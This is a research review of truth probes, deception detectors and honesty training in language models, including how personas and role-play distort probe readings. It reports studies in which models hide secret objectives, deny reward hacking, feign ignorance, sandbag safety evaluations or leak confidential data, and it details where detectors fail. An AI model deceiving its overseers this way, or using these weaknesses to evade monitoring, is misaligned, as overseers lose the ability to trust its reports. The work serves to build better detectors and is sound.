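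**Contested topics.** Whether light travels through an aether is settled, but no one can verify whether a language model has experiences, and a chat model's denial may itself be a habit from post-training. Gemma was also already less reliable about chakras than about general facts, at 77.8% against 99%, so the conversation had less to overcome. Lampinen and colleagues' results cannot rule out that contested topics are simply easier to shift. Their settled facts did not shift, but the conversations never disputed them, so they may have held because they were settled or because nobody mentioned them.

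**Earlier assertions.** A system prompt describes Darwin, and Sturgeon and colleagues' biographical facts are about his life. In the replayed conversations, the model has already supported the claims that the probe then tests. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) studied, on a smaller scale, how earlier sentences affect truth probes. For example, they told a model that "Four children are playing in some water" correctly describes a picture, then probed the statement that the children are wet. The probes generally responded to the earlier sentence, but irrelevant sentences often affected them too. When the researchers moved the model's representation of the first sentence along the truth direction, the probe's reading for the second sentence also moved. A model could therefore carry an accepted claim forward into its representation of what follows.

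Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found something similar for a model's own answers. He fitted a probe to Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to trivia questions, then applied the same probe after the user asked again. When the model repeated a wrong answer, the probe's score rose on 79 of 80 questions. It also rose when the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it. The probe tracked the answer the model settled on, whether or not it was true. On questions outside the probe's training set, however, this pattern did not hold for four of the other models he tested.

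False statements in the context do not always mislead a truth probe. Von Klinski and colleagues built a game that rewarded wrong answers, in which the model had already answered 16 questions about numbers, nearly all of them wrongly. On Gemma 3 27B, their probe still ranked the true answer to the next question first every time. But each round of the game included the correct answer and marked wrong answers as wrong, so the game was closer to opposite day or an open fiction than to the chakra conversation.

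In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used a different way of reading activations. They translated Qwen3-8B's intermediate activations into words and counted how often terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. When the system prompt merely stated a false fact, these terms appeared far more often than when it stated nothing, even while the model was processing a reply that treated the fact as true. The terms went away only after fine-tuning on documents about thousands of other false facts. However, Qwen3-8B is a small model, and the test covered a single reply rather than a whole conversation.

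Slocum and colleagues showed on Llama 3.3 70B that a system prompt with a strong enough argument can also reverse a truth probe. The effect may therefore depend on whether the text contains an earnest argument for the claim, rather than on whether it is a system prompt or a conversation. This fits most of the results so far, including the weak effect of stories, but none of these studies varied this factor alone.

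The effect doesn't seem to require a character either. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how far models' answers changed as text accumulated, without assigning personas. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and unsafe requests, GPT-5's stated positions had shifted by 54.7%. Grok 4's views on political questions shifted by 27.2% after it read long texts on political topics. The shift was smaller when models did their own research on the same topics (10.8% for Grok 4). Models' choices between tools that implied a position also changed. When one model tried to persuade another, stated positions moved within the first few rounds, while tool choices kept changing as the conversation went on.

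Geng and colleagues looked only at answers and actions, so it is unclear whether the models' internal representations also changed. Most of their questions are matters of opinion, so a changed answer isn't necessarily false. Their results suggest that models' answers and actions often shift in ordinary use, but they don't suggest that truth probes would fail when this happens.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

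A single experiment could test all four explanations without fine-tuning. Researchers would give Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B the same Darwin system prompt and train one robust probe on each model. They would then replay one of three scripts: no conversation, ten turns in which Darwin argues for the aether, or ten equally long turns in which he discusses beetles. After each script, they would calculate the margin for questions about the aether, general science, and continental drift, which Darwin would have rejected but never mentions in the scripts. A matching set of scripts in which the model does or doesn't claim to have experiences would cover the contested topic.

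| If the cause is … | … the results should look like this |
|---|---|
| Earlier assertions | The aether margin reverses after Darwin argues for the aether, but not after he talks about beetles. The margin for continental drift stays positive. |
| Contested topics | The aether margin stays positive even after Darwin argues for the aether. Only the margin for the model's experiences reverses. |
| Different models | The same scripts reverse the margin on Gemma but not on Llama. |
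| Readout position | After the same script, the margin reverses in the model's turn but not in the user's. |

The beetle conversation could also produce a result that is not in the table. If the margins for the aether and continental drift both fell after it, time spent in character would be enough to lower them, and the model would be adopting Darwin's outlook without having argued for any of it. That would be much stronger evidence for persona-specific beliefs than a reversal on claims the model had just defended. Another version, in which the user makes all the arguments for the aether, would show whether it matters who asserts the claim.

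Several causes could act together, so testing them in combination matters as much as comparing them separately. Von Klinski and colleagues leave drift over long conversations to future work, and their personas and questions would be a convenient starting point for studying it.

### What a reversed probe means for an auditor

Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversals as role-play rather than a deeper change in what the model knows or believes. The debate is their best evidence, because a model that had lost a fact could hardly recover it every time it switched sides. Replaying another model's conversation also works about as well as letting Gemma write its own, which fits their interpretation.

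Their interpretation makes it unlikely that the conversations damaged the model's stored knowledge, but it does not otherwise favour the shared-belief picture. Splitting up a probe's score as before shows that the change r(s, p) was large for claims that the role disputes and close to zero for the rest, as the persona-specific-belief picture predicts. If belief means what probes and behaviour jointly indicate, the model believed the claims about chakras while it played that part.

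The probe may instead have been tracking the speaker's beliefs from the start, which is consistent with the opposite-day training. A result from Von Klinski and colleagues counts against this. They told Gemma to play Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and their probe almost always ranked the correct product above Nora's answer (AUROC 0.999). However, Nora's false belief came only from a line in the prompt, and she had never argued for it.

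Under each of these explanations, an auditor would see the probe give a false answer a high score. The usual check, testing the probe on general facts with known answers, would not have revealed the problem, because the probe would have done well on those facts even in the middle of the chakra conversation. Lampinen and colleagues took their readings after the answer token, so their results don't show whether the model uses this representation to choose its answers. They also studied too few conversations to tell how often such reversals happen.

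The role-play interpretation suggests a remedy. If the effect lasts only as long as the role, the auditor can ask the model the same question in a fresh context and compare the probe readings. This works for chakras and the aether, because the model learned about them in training, but not for facts that exist only in the conversation. If an AI agent deletes a file during a long task and then denies it, a fresh copy of the model has no information about the file. The auditor then has to rely on a probe reading from the original context, which may have reversed the reading.

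## Why a lie detector needs more than shared beliefs

A probe that perfectly separated true from false statements under every persona would still not be a lie detector, because speakers say false things for many reasons. To lie, a speaker has to assert something it believes is false, intending someone else to believe it. The benchmark *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) requires only that the speaker believes the statement is false, not that it intends to deceive.

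In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) want to detect *strategic deception*, in which an AI system systematically tries to give somebody a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They exclude errors, as well as statements the model knows are false but makes without intending to deceive. They focus on strategic deception because developers can measure a habit like flattery from a model's outputs and train it away, but a model that deceives strategically might also try to defeat the measurements.

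### Four speakers and one lie

Four cases show how the two parts of the definition come apart. In each one, a model says something false.

| Case | Does the speaker believe it? | Does the speaker intend to deceive the user? | Is it a lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model helps a user rehearse *Othello* and, as Iago, slanders Desdemona | no | no | no |
| The Assistant gives a wrong date that it learned in training | yes | no | no |
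| Aristotle, with beliefs of his own, says that the Sun orbits the Earth | yes | no | no |
| The Assistant says it does not know an answer that it does know | no | yes | yes |

Iago means to deceive Othello, but the model playing him is not trying to deceive the person who asked for the rehearsal. A detector that picks up the character's intention would still flag the rehearsal, and so would one that compares the model's statements with its beliefs. Only the denial of knowledge meets the full definition, and even then someone has to establish that the model intended to deceive.

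Smith and colleagues borrow a test for deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. They count only the bluff as the kind of deception that matters. To tell a bluff from a reflex, one can change what the listener believes and see whether the behaviour changes. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden, and keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, has probably just learned that whining opens doors. One could run the same test on the Assistant by telling it that the user has already seen it answer the question correctly. If it still repeats the denial, the denial looks more like a trained response than an attempt to mislead.

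### Too many alarms or too few

Even a perfect truth probe has problems, whether beliefs are shared or persona-specific. When a user asks a model to play Aristotle, it may say that the Sun orbits the Earth. If beliefs are shared, the probe flags this statement, even though the model is playing a role the user requested and has misled nobody. If beliefs are persona-specific, the statement is a sincere mistake and the probe passes it. That result fits the definition of lying, but a reader who didn't know about the persona prompt would still end up with a false belief.

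Von Klinski and colleagues stipulate that anything contradicting the Assistant's default belief is a lie. An auditor who adopts this rule can catch sincere falsehoods but must accept alarms on innocent role-play. This seems reasonable for a product that answers medical questions, but much less so for one that writes fiction. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that developers would prefer a probe that can distinguish worrying behaviour from harmless role-play.

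*Many Are My Names* (2026) looked for an actor behind the role in a Gemma model, using sparse autoencoders, which decompose activations into many separate features. Features that produce the Assistant's characteristic traits were active in about 82% of samples when the model spoke as the Assistant and in about 57% when it played one of four personas. A feature linked to being an artificial system was active in 47% to 99% of samples, depending on the persona. The Assistant's manner therefore does not disappear during role-play, which fits the idea of an actor. But these features concern traits and identity, and a model could keep them while adopting the character's beliefs about astronomy. Beckmann and Butlin read the results on preferences and on factuality in long conversations as signs that representations depend on the persona, which would leave no independent judgement behind the role.

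The same uncertainty affects the data that researchers use to test detectors. The Assistant rarely lies, so researchers often put a model in a fictional scenario that gives it a reason to lie. Smith and colleagues argue that it is unclear whether the model is deceiving anyone or merely following an instruction to play a deceiver. They also give examples in which a prompt seems to change what the model believes, so a statement labelled as a lie may be an honest answer.

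### Training a probe on the act of deceiving

Deception probes look for the act itself, and the best-known design comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). Natarajan and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Take a short factual statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal.
2. Present it twice as the model's own response. One copy follows the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world." The other follows the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest".
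3. Record the residual stream at every token of the statement except the last five, which would reveal whether the statement is true.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts which instruction came first.

Since the response is the same in both copies, the probe can use only the effect of the instruction. Surprisingly, it reached AUROCs above 0.96 in other tests, including ones where a model hid insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations.

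How well a probe detects lies depends heavily on the instructions used to train it. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of instructions, facts, layers and tokens. On Gemma 2 9B, the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance and the choice of facts for 2.5%. When they repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%. The default pair of instructions averaged an AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets on Gemma, but performance varied widely between datasets. The pair scored 0.984 on a game in which the model is told to mislead, and 0.374 on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they know. A pair of instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the MASK score to 0.697.

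If an oracle picked the best pair for each dataset, the average would be 0.797, compared with 0.721 for the best single pair chosen in advance. Natarajan and colleagues therefore recommend matching a probe to a specific threat, which requires an auditor to know beforehand what kind of deception to expect.

Both of the original instructions also tell the model to pretend, so the probe learns to distinguish two characters, an honest person and a deceptive one. The deceptive person is a role, just as Iago is, so the probe would likely flag a model playing Iago too. In practice, these probes do flag harmless fiction and role-play. Natarajan and colleagues cite work by Parrack and colleagues on this problem and suggest that the probes may partly separate factual from creative writing.

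*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) raises the related objection that the training label records whether the instruction was deceptive, not whether the response was. In a game where the model answered falsely only some of the time, probes trained on that label did not rank the actual lies consistently.

### Detecting the persona instead of the lie

Von Klinski and colleagues separated the effect of the prompt from that of the answer. In one test, each answer from Llama 3.3 70B followed the prompt that had produced it, so true answers came after "You are a helpful assistant" and false ones after a persona prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." A probe could classify every answer correctly by recognising the persona. In a second test, they placed the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt, so recognising the persona could not distinguish them.

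Another experiment tested whether probes track obedience. The instruction was to solve a sum and put the result in square brackets. Correct answers broke this instruction by using round brackets, while incorrect answers used square ones. The table shows the AUROC for ranking correct answers as more truthful than incorrect ones.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Brackets |
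|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Simple facts, some with an instruction to answer wrongly (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

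The instruction-pair probe scored reasonably well when the two answers had different prompts, but did slightly worse than guessing when they shared one. Much of its earlier score must have come from the difference between the prompts. The probe trained on characters with motives did better when the prompt was shared, perhaps because its training scenarios resemble role-play.

The most interesting failure was the "Did you lie?" probe, which scored 0.328 when the model played a flat-earther because it tended to treat the true answer as the lie. That would be correct for a sincere flat-earther, who would not believe the true answer he was giving. The probe may simply have been tracking obedience, since it made the same mistake in the bracket test. On Gemma 4 31B, however, it passed the bracket test almost perfectly, along with tests for the likelihood of an answer and for a persona's stated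 belief, yet scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt. None of the three tested confounders explains that score, so possible causes include a belief that comes with playing a familiar character and unidentified confounders.

Von Klinski and colleagues' probe performs by far the best, but it learned to recognise factually wrong answers. It would flag a sincere flat-earther, and presumably also an actor playing one. Its success under personas therefore shows that it can identify answers that contradict the Assistant, but not that it can detect deceit.

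### The lies that detectors miss

*Liars' Bench* tests detectors on a wider range of lies. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest responses generated by four open-weight models. Some of the models lie because a game or a system prompt requires it. Others conceal insider trading or withhold information that might be harmful. Two datasets come from model organisms, one of which has information about the user's gender but denies it.

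Probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions performed close to chance on most of the datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. They did worst on lies about knowledge, in which a model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere. On Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's standard probe scored an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies, meaning it usually gave the honest answers higher deception scores. Al Zami and colleagues got 0.936 with the same method at the model's middle layer, but that probe flagged none of the 139 lies at the 1% threshold.

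Even the best detector overall, a language model that read the transcripts, could not detect the lies about knowledge. When a model says "I do not know the answer", the transcript is the same whether or not the model is lying. Existing detectors are therefore worst at catching the Assistant that conceals what it knows, which is the one clear liar among the four cases.

### Traits that look different in another persona

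A deceit detector relies on the model representing deceit in much the same way whichever persona is speaking. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this for character traits. Researchers usually extract a *trait vector*, a direction in activation space that corresponds to a trait such as assertiveness, while the model speaks as the Assistant. Extracting the vectors again under prompted personas gave different directions for the same trait. The differences were consistent across traits and personas, and they came with differences in probe performance and steering effects. A probe might therefore get worse as the model moves away from the Assistant persona, when a monitor is most useful.

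Even when the direction changes, though, the old one may still work, as Gilg and colleagues found for preferences. To find out whether a deception probe still works in a new persona, an auditor has to test it on labelled lies told in that persona, as von Klinski and colleagues did for falsehoods.

### Building a detector out of characters

If every deception probe is partly a contrast between characters, researchers may as well choose the characters carefully. Mahadik and Skapars (2026) did this in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, starting from Lu and colleagues' map of persona space.

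Lu and colleagues placed each role on that map by combining five system prompts with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. They used another model to discard responses that did not express the role, then averaged the activations over the rest to get the role's vector. Between 4 and 19 dimensions, depending on the model, captured 70% of the variation among these vectors. The *Assistant Axis* is the Assistant's average activation minus the average of the role vectors. Pushing activations away from the Assistant along this axis made models take on other identities more readily. Keeping activations within the normal range on it reduced harmful and bizarre replies.

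The axis measures how much a model is acting like the Assistant, which is a poor proxy for honesty. The two are related, since "transparent" is among the traits near the Assistant's end, while "enigmatic" and "subversive" are near the other. But a model playing a bard scores far from the Assistant without deceiving anybody, and an Assistant that quietly withholds information may not move along the axis at all.

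Mahadik and Skapars therefore built an axis specifically for deception. They prompted Llama 3.2 3B to play eight deceptive characters, among them a spin doctor, a gatekeeper and a "plausible denier", and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower, an archivist and a fact checker. Each character answered ten questions about whether to leave out damaging information, under two versions of its prompt. They averaged the activations at layer 14 for each character and used the result in two ways:

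- The *contrast direction* is the average of the deceptive characters minus the average of the honest ones. A response's position along it serves as a deception score, with no labelled lies needed.
- *Persona coordinates* are a response's positions along the three main dimensions on which the characters vary. A logistic regression then learns to detect lies from these three numbers instead of from thousands of activations.

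Mahadik and Skapars tested the contrast direction and probes trained on persona coordinates using ten datasets. Five concern deception: AI Liar, Roleplaying, and three sets from *Liars' Bench* (the convincing game, instructed deception and harm-pressure choice). The other five concern *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear, and include three sets on validation, indirectness and framing. Mahadik and Skapars report that the contrast direction transferred to unseen datasets better than chance. The persona probes also beat ordinary probes on most pairs of training and test sets. They improved most where ordinary probes had failed, and did worse in some cases where ordinary probes had done well. Results on Llama 3 8B were broadly similar. The test sets are small, with between 22 and 201 examples each, and both models are far smaller than those an auditor would worry about.

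Al Zami and colleagues repeated the work on Llama 3.3 70B, training each probe on one dataset and averaging its AUROC on the others. An ordinary probe scored 0.732 and a probe on three persona coordinates scored 0.639, the opposite of the result on small models. The contrast direction did better than both, at 0.832, and adding ten roles that involve knowing or not knowing an answer raised this to 0.916. Contrasts between randomly chosen characters rarely exceed 0.828, so the choice of honest and deceptive characters matters. It is less clear that the ten extra roles matter, because adding random roles to a random contrast sometimes produced as large a gain.

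Another of their results casts doubt on whether the direction represents deceit. A contrast between sycophants and blunt critics, which included no deceptive characters, scored 0.936 when they excluded the lies about knowledge, slightly above the 0.917 for the extended deception contrast. Flatterers and spin doctors may share a willingness to put effect before accuracy, but they might equally share a smooth way of talking.

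Al Zami and colleagues could test the lies about knowledge more strictly by comparing responses with identical wording. On Llama, 78 false denials and 112 honest ones consisted only of the sentence "I do not know the answer." The original contrast scored 0.715 on these and the extended one 0.721, both below the 0.733 that 2.5% of random directions exceeded. Across the whole dataset, a contrast made only from the new roles flagged 88% of the lies about knowledge but also 95% of the honest denials, because it had learned to detect the wording of a denial.

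A direction that measures knowledge regardless of character worked better. It is the difference between the model's average activations on the same denial when it follows 60 questions the model could answer and when it follows 60 that nobody could. This direction scored 0.793 on the identical sentences from Llama and 0.840 on those from Mistral Small 3.1 24B. It barely beat random directions on Qwen 2.5 72B and did not beat them on Gemma 3 27B, where only 34 lies were available. The lies and the honest denials also answered different questions, so some of the signal may come from the topic.

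On Qwen, the extended persona contrast did worse than an ordinary probe, even with prompts that kept the model in role much more often. Al Zami and colleagues also scored their detectors on eight datasets from an outside competition, mostly made up of lies by model organisms. The extended contrast averaged 0.705, compared with 0.784 for a probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions. Persona contrasts are a promising extra source of evidence, but the case for replacing ordinary deception probes with them is weak so far.

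### What answers to unrelated questions reveal

Some lie detectors use only a model's outputs. In 2023, Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed one that asks a model suspected of lying a series of unrelated questions and looks for a pattern in the answers. The idea is that lying leaves a model in a state that affects what it says next.

A persona could leave such a trace too. Radmard (2025), in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, prompted models to adopt either a well-behaved persona or one that gives unsafe advice in one area, and had them answer questions in that area. He then asked nonsense questions such as "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?" and recorded how strongly the model leaned towards "yes" or "no". These leanings helped identify the persona. Copying a selection of the questions and one-word answers into a new conversation usually pushed the model towards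 the behaviour of the persona that had given those answers.

The evidence is thin. Radmard selected the questions that separated the personas best, the effects differed between Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.1 8B, and moderators of the forum LessWrong rejected his post as below their standard. In his experiment, the badly behaved persona also gave bad advice, so the answers could reflect the character, the advice or both. This concern does not depend on the details of his results, because the same ambiguity arises whenever a researcher produces lies by asking a model to be a liar.

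To test whether the detector tracks lying or the persona, the Assistant and a villain would each tell the truth about some questions and lie about others. The detector would see only their answers to the unrelated questions that follow. If it tracks lying, it should flag the Assistant after it lies and pass the villain after it tells the truth, whereas a detector that tracks the persona should do the opposite.

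### A worked example of false alarms

Even a detector that really responds to lying can become almost useless when the persona changes. In an example with invented numbers, a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are lies. When the model speaks as the Assistant, the detector's scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for honest answers and one centred on 3 for lies, both with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is about 0.98. An auditor sets the threshold at 2.326, and 1% of honest answers score above it.

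| Situation | Honest answers flagged | Lies flagged | Share of flags that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 99 | 75 | 43% |
| Persona that raises every score by 1 | 915 | 95 | 9% |
| Persona that lowers every score by 1 | 4 | 37 | 90% |
| Assistant, with actor's lines as 500 of the 9,900 honest answers | 469 | 75 | 14% |

Fewer than half of the flags are correct even for the Assistant, because honest answers outnumber lies by 99 to 1. A persona that adds one point to every score doesn't change the AUROC, since this is a pure offset in the earlier decomposition, but it makes more than nine in ten flags false. A persona that subtracts one point is more dangerous, because the detector then misses 63 of the 100 lies. It still appears to work well, since nearly every flag is correct.

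An auditor can correct a uniform shift by moving the threshold, using answers that the persona is known to have given honestly. For Aristotle, these could be statements that he and the Assistant would both accept, such as that Athens is in Greece. Moving the threshold would not separate the actor's lines in the last row from lies. That row assumes a detector that responds to any mismatch between speech and belief, so 375 of the 500 lines exceed the threshold, the same proportion as for lies. Raising the threshold would reduce both proportions equally. To tell them apart, the detector would need to account for the user's request for a performance, which a probe for the model's beliefs does not measure.

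## Whether honesty training on the Assistant reaches other personas

Developers can also try to train a model not to lie. Honesty training typically uses conversations in which the Assistant tells the truth or admits to something it did. If the training works, an auditor can ask the Assistant about its conduct. It is less clear whether the training still works when the model speaks as a character who never appeared in those conversations.

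### Belief and reporting policy

Honesty training could change what a model represents as true. It could also change a persona's *reporting policy*, which is how the persona's statements depend on what the model represents as true while that persona is speaking. A mechanic and a used-car salesman may both know that a car's brakes are worn, but only the mechanic tells the buyer. Similarly, a model's personas can have different reporting policies even if they all share the same beliefs.

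Suppose developers successfully train the Assistant to be honest. The table shows what three characters might then say: the Assistant after cheating on a coding test, the salesman who knows about the brakes, and Aristotle.

| Result of the training | Assistant, on the test | Salesman, on the brakes | Aristotle, on the heavens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the Assistant becomes honest | admits cheating | says they are fine | says the Sun orbits the Earth |
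| Every persona becomes honest, and beliefs are shared | admits cheating | says they are worn | says the Earth orbits the Sun |
| Every persona becomes honest, and beliefs are persona-specific | admits cheating | says they are worn | says the Sun orbits the Earth |

If an Aristotle persona still defends geocentrism after honesty training on the Assistant, the training may not have reached that persona, or the persona may sincerely believe the claim. A salesman persona who knows the truth and has a reason to hide it is a better test. Developers may not want honesty to spread to every persona, since a user who asks for Aristotle does not want him to reject geocentrism.

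Shared beliefs would not be enough to spread the Assistant's honesty to other personas. The training examples contain only the Assistant's answers, so a model that is truthful as the Assistant and deceitful as the salesman fits them perfectly. Pretraining taught the model to write convincing liars, and users expect it to play the roles they ask for, so there is also some pressure to keep the salesman deceitful. Under the persona selection model, too, the Assistant's honest answers are evidence about the Assistant's character but not about salesmen.

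Models can learn different policies for different personas. Betley et al. found in *Tell Me About Yourself* that models fine-tuned to make risky choices could describe that policy in words. Models could also correctly match different learned policies to different personas, so they had some knowledge of each persona's policy and kept the policies separate.

However, all personas use the same parameters, so training one may affect the others. Marks and colleagues describe a possible case, in which they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that promised a probability puzzle if a coin landed heads and a request to work out how to poison a city's water supply if it landed tails. When the model continued the message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many such messages, the pretrained version of the model typically gave the two outcomes about equal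 probability. One explanation is *persona leakage*, in which the Assistant's traits become more likely in everything the model writes. Another is that the network has acquired preferences of its own that match the Assistant's. Under either explanation, training the Assistant affected text that was supposed to be the user's, although the effect concerned preferences and not honesty.

### Training a model to confess

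In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to answer as usual and then write a separate *confession*. According to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026), training rewards the confession for honesty regardless of how well the model did the task, so the model doesn't need to hide a shortcut to protect its score. Dietz and colleagues report that the confessions rarely missed misbehaviour, but their summary mentions no tests with other personas. The method also trains for honesty specifically in the confession, so even the Assistant can give a misleading answer and then confess honestly.

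A method described on OpenAI's alignment blog trains agents to report their own misconduct as they act. Researchers instructed agents in 45 artificial environments to pursue a hidden side task alongside the user's task. They then inserted calls to a tool for reporting scheming into the transcripts and fine-tuned models on about 400 pairs of them. In one later test, an agent sent confidential information to a competitor without any instruction to misbehave, but it also called the reporting tool. Reporting therefore extended from assigned misconduct to misconduct nobody had requested, which is encouraging, but this does not show that it extended to another persona.

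Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used much simpler examples. Their *self-report fine-tuning* works as follows:

1. Researchers generate 385 school-level questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer.
2. They write two conversations for each question. The Assistant answers correctly in one and incorrectly in the other.
3. The user asks whether the answer was true, and the Assistant replies honestly in both cases.
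4. They fine-tune GPT-4.1 on everything the Assistant says in these 770 conversations, so the model learns to give false answers as well as to admit them.

Li and colleagues then gave the model long tasks, with a system prompt that set an objective and told the model to keep it secret. In one task, it had to organise a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective when asked. The fine-tuned model reliably admitted to having one, with an F1 score of 0.98, and made false admissions in at most 1% of cases. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model.

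In one variation, they collected difficult questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same answer each time. When they trained the model to call the correct answer true and its own answer false, the effect on hidden objectives mostly disappeared. When they trained it to call its own answer true, much of the effect came back. Honesty therefore spread further when the admissions matched the model's beliefs than when they matched the facts, which suggests that training changed how the model reports its beliefs, not just how it classifies answers. If this change also reached the Aristotle persona, and that persona had beliefs of its own, it would defend geocentrism more openly.

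The main experiments tested the Assistant, sometimes as a tutor, with a hidden goal in its instructions. None of them involved a character with a different view of the world. Li and colleagues also used a system prompt describing an honest persona, but during fine-tuning, to study how the framing of the examples affects what the model learns.

Their secrecy instruction also complicates the result, because the model has to disobey its system prompt to confess. After fine-tuning, the model followed system instructions that conflicted with a user's request 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this drop probably contributed to the confessions without being the main cause. It would matter in a test with personas, which usually come from system prompts too. If a fine-tuned model playing a salesman admitted that the brakes were worn, it might have become more honest in that role,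 or it might just have stopped playing it.

### The cost of practising lies

Training the model to give the false answers is essential. When Li and colleagues trained it only on the admissions, with the false answers already filled in, questioning recovered no details of its hidden objectives. But training a model to give false answers can also make it less accurate. Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 on factual questions that the original model could answer. A model trained by the original recipe got 43% wrong, and one trained by their own version of it got 48% wrong. The original model got 9% wrong when asked again.

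They tried to avoid this by replacing the invented false answers with GPT-4.1's own mistakes. The error rate fell to 11%, but the honesty carried over less well. In one test, they prompted the model to argue for an answer and conceal any mistake. The model trained on invented errors admitted wrong answers 48 percentage points more often than it falsely admitted errors in correct ones. For the model trained on its own mistakes, the difference was 5 points, about the same as with no training. These results come from a single model, mostly with one training run per condition.

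The natural explanation is that a model believes its own mistakes, so training it to disown them does not teach it to report its beliefs. Chaurasia and colleagues tested this by comparing mistakes the model made in 13% of its answers, on average, with mistakes it made in 65%. The two sets gave nearly the same results on hidden objectives, which counts against the simplest version of that explanation. The researchers still suspect that consistency with the model's beliefs matters, but cannot inspect GPT-4.1's activations to check.

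### Comparing honesty techniques

Wang and colleagues searched for a "truth serum" that would make any model truthful to the best of its knowledge. They tested many techniques on models that lie and measured how often the models told the truth, or how well a detector identified the lies. Fine-tuning on general anti-deception data and prompts that encourage honesty did best. The fine-tuning raised the honesty rate from 27% to 65% across five test settings, according to *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary published by DAIR.AI Academy.

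The same summary reports that models could often identify their own lies when asked separately, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88. The models evidently had access to information that contradicted their earlier statements, and a different question often elicited it. One would expect this if the lies came from a reporting policy rather than a false belief.

One of the settings uses a model that answers wrongly when a prompt hints at harmful intent, and another uses a model that fails at mathematics without a password. Both change the context but keep the Assistant as the speaker, so they test whether honesty training works across contexts, not across characters. Its effect on other characters would need separate testing, especially since Hopkins and colleagues found that fine-tuned lie detectors did poorly outside their training cases.

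A result on a model organism is informative only if the model believes the opposite of what it says. Training a model to say that the sky is green might leave its old belief in place, replace that belief, or make it repeat the claim automatically without any underlying belief. Cooney and colleagues found that existing model organisms often fail this requirement. They built 13 new ones and checked for the hidden belief in the reasoning the models write before answering. Without such a check, honesty training might appear to fail on a model that has no hidden belief to reveal.

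### A second persona that reviews the first

Dietz and colleagues left the Assistant's policy alone and trained a second persona to be honest about what the Assistant had done. They used a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of additional weights that one can switch on and off. The procedure has four steps:

1. The Assistant answers the user with the adapter off.
2. The system adds a short prompt after the answer. One kind of prompt is in the first person and announces that the model's personality has changed and that it will now review its behaviour honestly. Another is a message from a user who claims to be investigating.
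3. With the adapter on, the model writes a review of the answer, ending in "PASS" or "FAIL".
4. The system deletes the review before the conversation continues.

The adapter is off while the Assistant generates its answers, so the honest persona cannot affect them. Developers can therefore make the reviewer as suspicious as they like without making the Assistant's answers worse.

To train the reviewer, Dietz and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write tasks with two system prompts each, one neutral and one encouraging misbehaviour, such as flattering an essay's writer. The model answered the task under one of the prompts, and Claude wrote the review that the honest persona should give. Claude could compare the answers to both prompts and knew which prompt had produced each. This extra information matters because of the latent-knowledge problem. A reviewer trained on judgements that anyone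 could make from the answer alone might just learn to imitate an outside observer.

The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit invented biases in the system that scores its answers, a form of *reward hacking*. One bias favours answers that give a country's population in parentheses. Further training had taught the model never to admit this behaviour. Half of the answers under review exploited one of these biases, and the rest exploited none.

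| Reviewer | Biased answers flagged | Clean answers passed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model organism without the adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Honest persona, with training data from ordinary Llama | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Honest persona, with training data from the model organism | 96.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |

The headline comparison of 96% with 0% mixes two measures. The 0% is the share of biased answers that the model organism admitted to. Its overall accuracy was 50%, because it reported no bias in any answer and half of the answers were clean.

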